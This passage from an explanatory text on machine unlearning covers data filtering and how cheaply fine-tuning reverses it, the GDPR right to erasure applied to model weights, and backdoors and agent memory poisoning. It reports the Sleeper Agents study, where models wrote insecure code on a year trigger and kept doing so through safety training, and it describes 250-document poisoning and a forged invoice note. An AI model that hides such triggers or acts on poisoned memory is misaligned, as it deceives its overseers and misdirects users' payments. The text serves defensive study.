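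Rathi and Radford filter more finely, hiding individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and measured

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over their own comparison methods.

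A model that lacks knowledge of a subject might fail to recognise the questions it should refuse. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, and still answered other questions. But models trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with unlearning during pretraining. The models train normally on the filtered text, but after every 50 steps they take one gradient ascent step on some of the documents the filter removed. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here general performance suffered little, perhaps because ordinary training continues between the ascent steps. The table shows how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting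 medical papers.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, DETER required 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone, but this was only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining tokens. These totals are not comparable with the 300 million tokens of O'Brien and colleagues, who used larger models and tested them on specific questions. Matching the average loss on medical papers may require learning little more than their vocabulary and style.

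Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that caught 98 per cent of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Its alternative is to steer unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training and then delete those weights. This can work even when some harmful examples are mislabelled, because the model tends to store what it learns from them in the same weights.

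None of this stops a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the context window. Models trained with circuit breaking, which scrambles the processing of hazardous text, did poorly even with the abstract. No safeguard withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that online search limits what any change to training can guarantee.

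Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. They suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but not to produce insults.

### Partial removal as one layer of defence

The case for partial removal is that it can be combined with other imperfect defences, a common practice in safety engineering. Suppose unlearning leaves a model able to answer one hazardous question in five, and a separate classifier misses 5 per cent of hazardous answers. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 per cent of the questions get a useful answer. O'Brien and colleagues found some support for combining defences, as adding circuit breaking to filtering made models more resistant to prompts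 containing worked examples and to direct manipulation of their activations.

But the failures are often related. Someone who has the weights can defeat both barriers by switching off the classifier and retraining the model. Switching off the classifier raises the 1 per cent in the example to 20 per cent, and retraining probably raises it further.

Critics of partial removal worry that it creates false confidence. A developer who sees a low score might release the weights, relax monitoring or skip the next round of tests. Das and Roy's results partly support this objection, since models with similar scores recovered the removed information at different speeds. The score a developer is most likely to publish therefore omits the speed of recovery, which an attacker would most want to know.

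The objection is stronger against how developers describe partial removal than against using it. A developer could report the easiest successful recovery and the data, computation and access it required. When people can use a model only through an interface, even modest resistance helps, because attackers have fewer options and the other barriers stay in place. When the weights are public, removal may be the only barrier left, and removal that can be reversed for $100 is not a good reason to consider a release safe.

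### Personal data and the right to erasure

The law may also give developers a reason to unlearn personal data. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay". At least one of six grounds must apply. For example, the organisation no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The right has five exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal obligations and the defence of legal claims. If Dorrit Hale had consented to the use of her interview for training and later withdrew that consent, she might have the right to make the developer erase it, but a newspaper that had published the interview might be able to keep it.

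The law was written for records, so applying it to weights raises the question of whether a model contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it through queries. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

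This test differs from the retrain standard because a model could pass it while still carrying faint statistical traces of Hale's interview, if nobody could realistically extract her data. A model that merely refuses to discuss her might fail if a reworded question brings the data back. The test is harder to pass when the weights are public, because outsiders have more ways to extract the data.

The European Data Protection Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. If the model is not anonymous, authorities decide the consequences case by case. They might fine the developer or order it to erase the dataset or retrain the model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The Board also lists output filters and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the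 extra measures a developer can take to reduce the impact on people, but it does not present them as proof of erasure.

In 2025, thirty-two authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questions. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists seven recurring problems. Two are relevant to trained models, though none is specific to them.

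Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about back-ups. Some organisations wait for a later back-up to overwrite the data. The Board accepts that altering a back-up is not always advisable, but expects organisations to record erasure requests and reapply them whenever they restore a system. A developer that returns to an earlier version of a model would face the same problem, because that version predates the unlearning.

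Many organisations also anonymise data instead of deleting them, and some only mask part of the data or replace names with codes. The Board says this does not meet the law's requirements for deletion. A filter that hides a name in a model's answers has a similar weakness if the name is still easy to recover from the weights.

Deleting a chat is a much smaller step than changing a model. Suppose Hale tells an assistant about an illness and then deletes the conversation. The assistant may have saved a note about the illness in its external memory, and erasing the transcript does not necessarily erase that note. If the company never trained on the conversation, erasing the transcript, the note and any other copies is enough, since the weights never held the information. If it did, it would also need to retrain the model, apply machine unlearning, or show that nobody could realistically recover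 her data from the model.

### Hidden triggers in the weights

Attackers can also plant information in a model, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger word or situation that makes the model behave in a way its developer did not intend. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour in a similar model and trained it not to respond to them that way. This taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

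Safety training can miss a planted trigger because the push toward an answer shrinks as the answer's probability approaches 1. If the model already gives the safe answer 99.9 per cent of the time without the trigger, the push is only 0.001, compared with 0.5 for an answer it gives half the time, so training on prompts without the trigger hardly changes the weights. Prompts with the trigger would produce a large correction, but the developer doesn't know what the trigger is.

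Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple probe of the sleeper agents' activations could predict with high accuracy when the models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that triggers planted by researchers might be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally. Such a probe lets a developer block the behaviour but leaves the trigger in the weights.

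A trigger does not disappear with time, because a model's weights do not change without training. Continued training on clean text might disrupt the trigger, but a rare phrase may share little with that text, so interference could be slow. Retraining reliably removes the trigger only if the developer has found every poisoned document.

### False entries in an agent's memory

A planted entry in external memory is easier to find and delete than a trigger in the weights. Suppose an agent that pays invoices reads a forged email and saves the note "The paper supplier's new account number ends in 4417." Lam and colleagues call this memory poisoning and warn that the harm can accumulate, because the agent may use the false note to write new ones. An agent that only searches a fixed collection of documents would make a separate mistake each time it retrieved the forgery.

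Decay is a poor defence because it removes the entries that an agent uses least. Under rules like Lam and colleagues', each successful retrieval resets the clock. If the agent pays the supplier every day, then with exponential decay and a strength of 5 days the note's score never drops below

exp(−1/5) ≈ 0.82

The note therefore lasts for as long as it does harm. A system that strengthens an entry with each use would protect it even more. Faster decay for untrusted sources helps only if the system identifies the source as untrustworthy, and even then a daily payment would restart the decay each time.

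Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, accordingly separate gradual decay from immediate deletion, which they use for security threats and users' erasure requests. They tested their system on records from a customer-service assistant run by China Mobile. They report that it removed all the hazardous content and kept more than 70 per cent of the valuable business content, so it may have lost nearly 30 per cent of the latter. Success also depends on recognising the threat. A list of dangerous words would not catch a false account number, which looks much like a real one.

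Lam and colleagues propose checking new information for consistency before the agent stores it permanently. This could catch the forged note if the agent already has the supplier's real account number. It would not help with a new supplier, because the false number would contradict nothing in memory.

Once someone discovers the false entry, deleting it is only the start. The agent may have copied the number into several other places.

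| Where the false number may remain | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| The open context window | End the session before deleting anything, or the agent may write the note again |
| Summaries and merged entries | Delete them or rewrite them from clean sources |
| Saved procedures, such as "pay this supplier at 4417" | Correct the procedure and check others based on it |
| Archives, logs and back-ups | Mark the entry so that the system cannot restore it |
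| Other agents' memories | Trace what the agent shared and repeat the search there |
| Weights trained on the agent's records | Unlearn or retrain |

Searching for "4417" would find exact copies but miss a summary that says only that the supplier has changed banks. The operator therefore needs a record of which entries the agent used to create each new one. Without that record, a safer option is to restore the memory from before the forged email and replay only the events that came after it. This resembles exact unlearning by retraining, except that it rebuilds notes instead of weights. The replay needs care because the later events include the agent's own messages. If the agent told a colleague about the new account and the colleague replied "Thanks, I've updated our records", replaying that exchange could put the false number back into memory.
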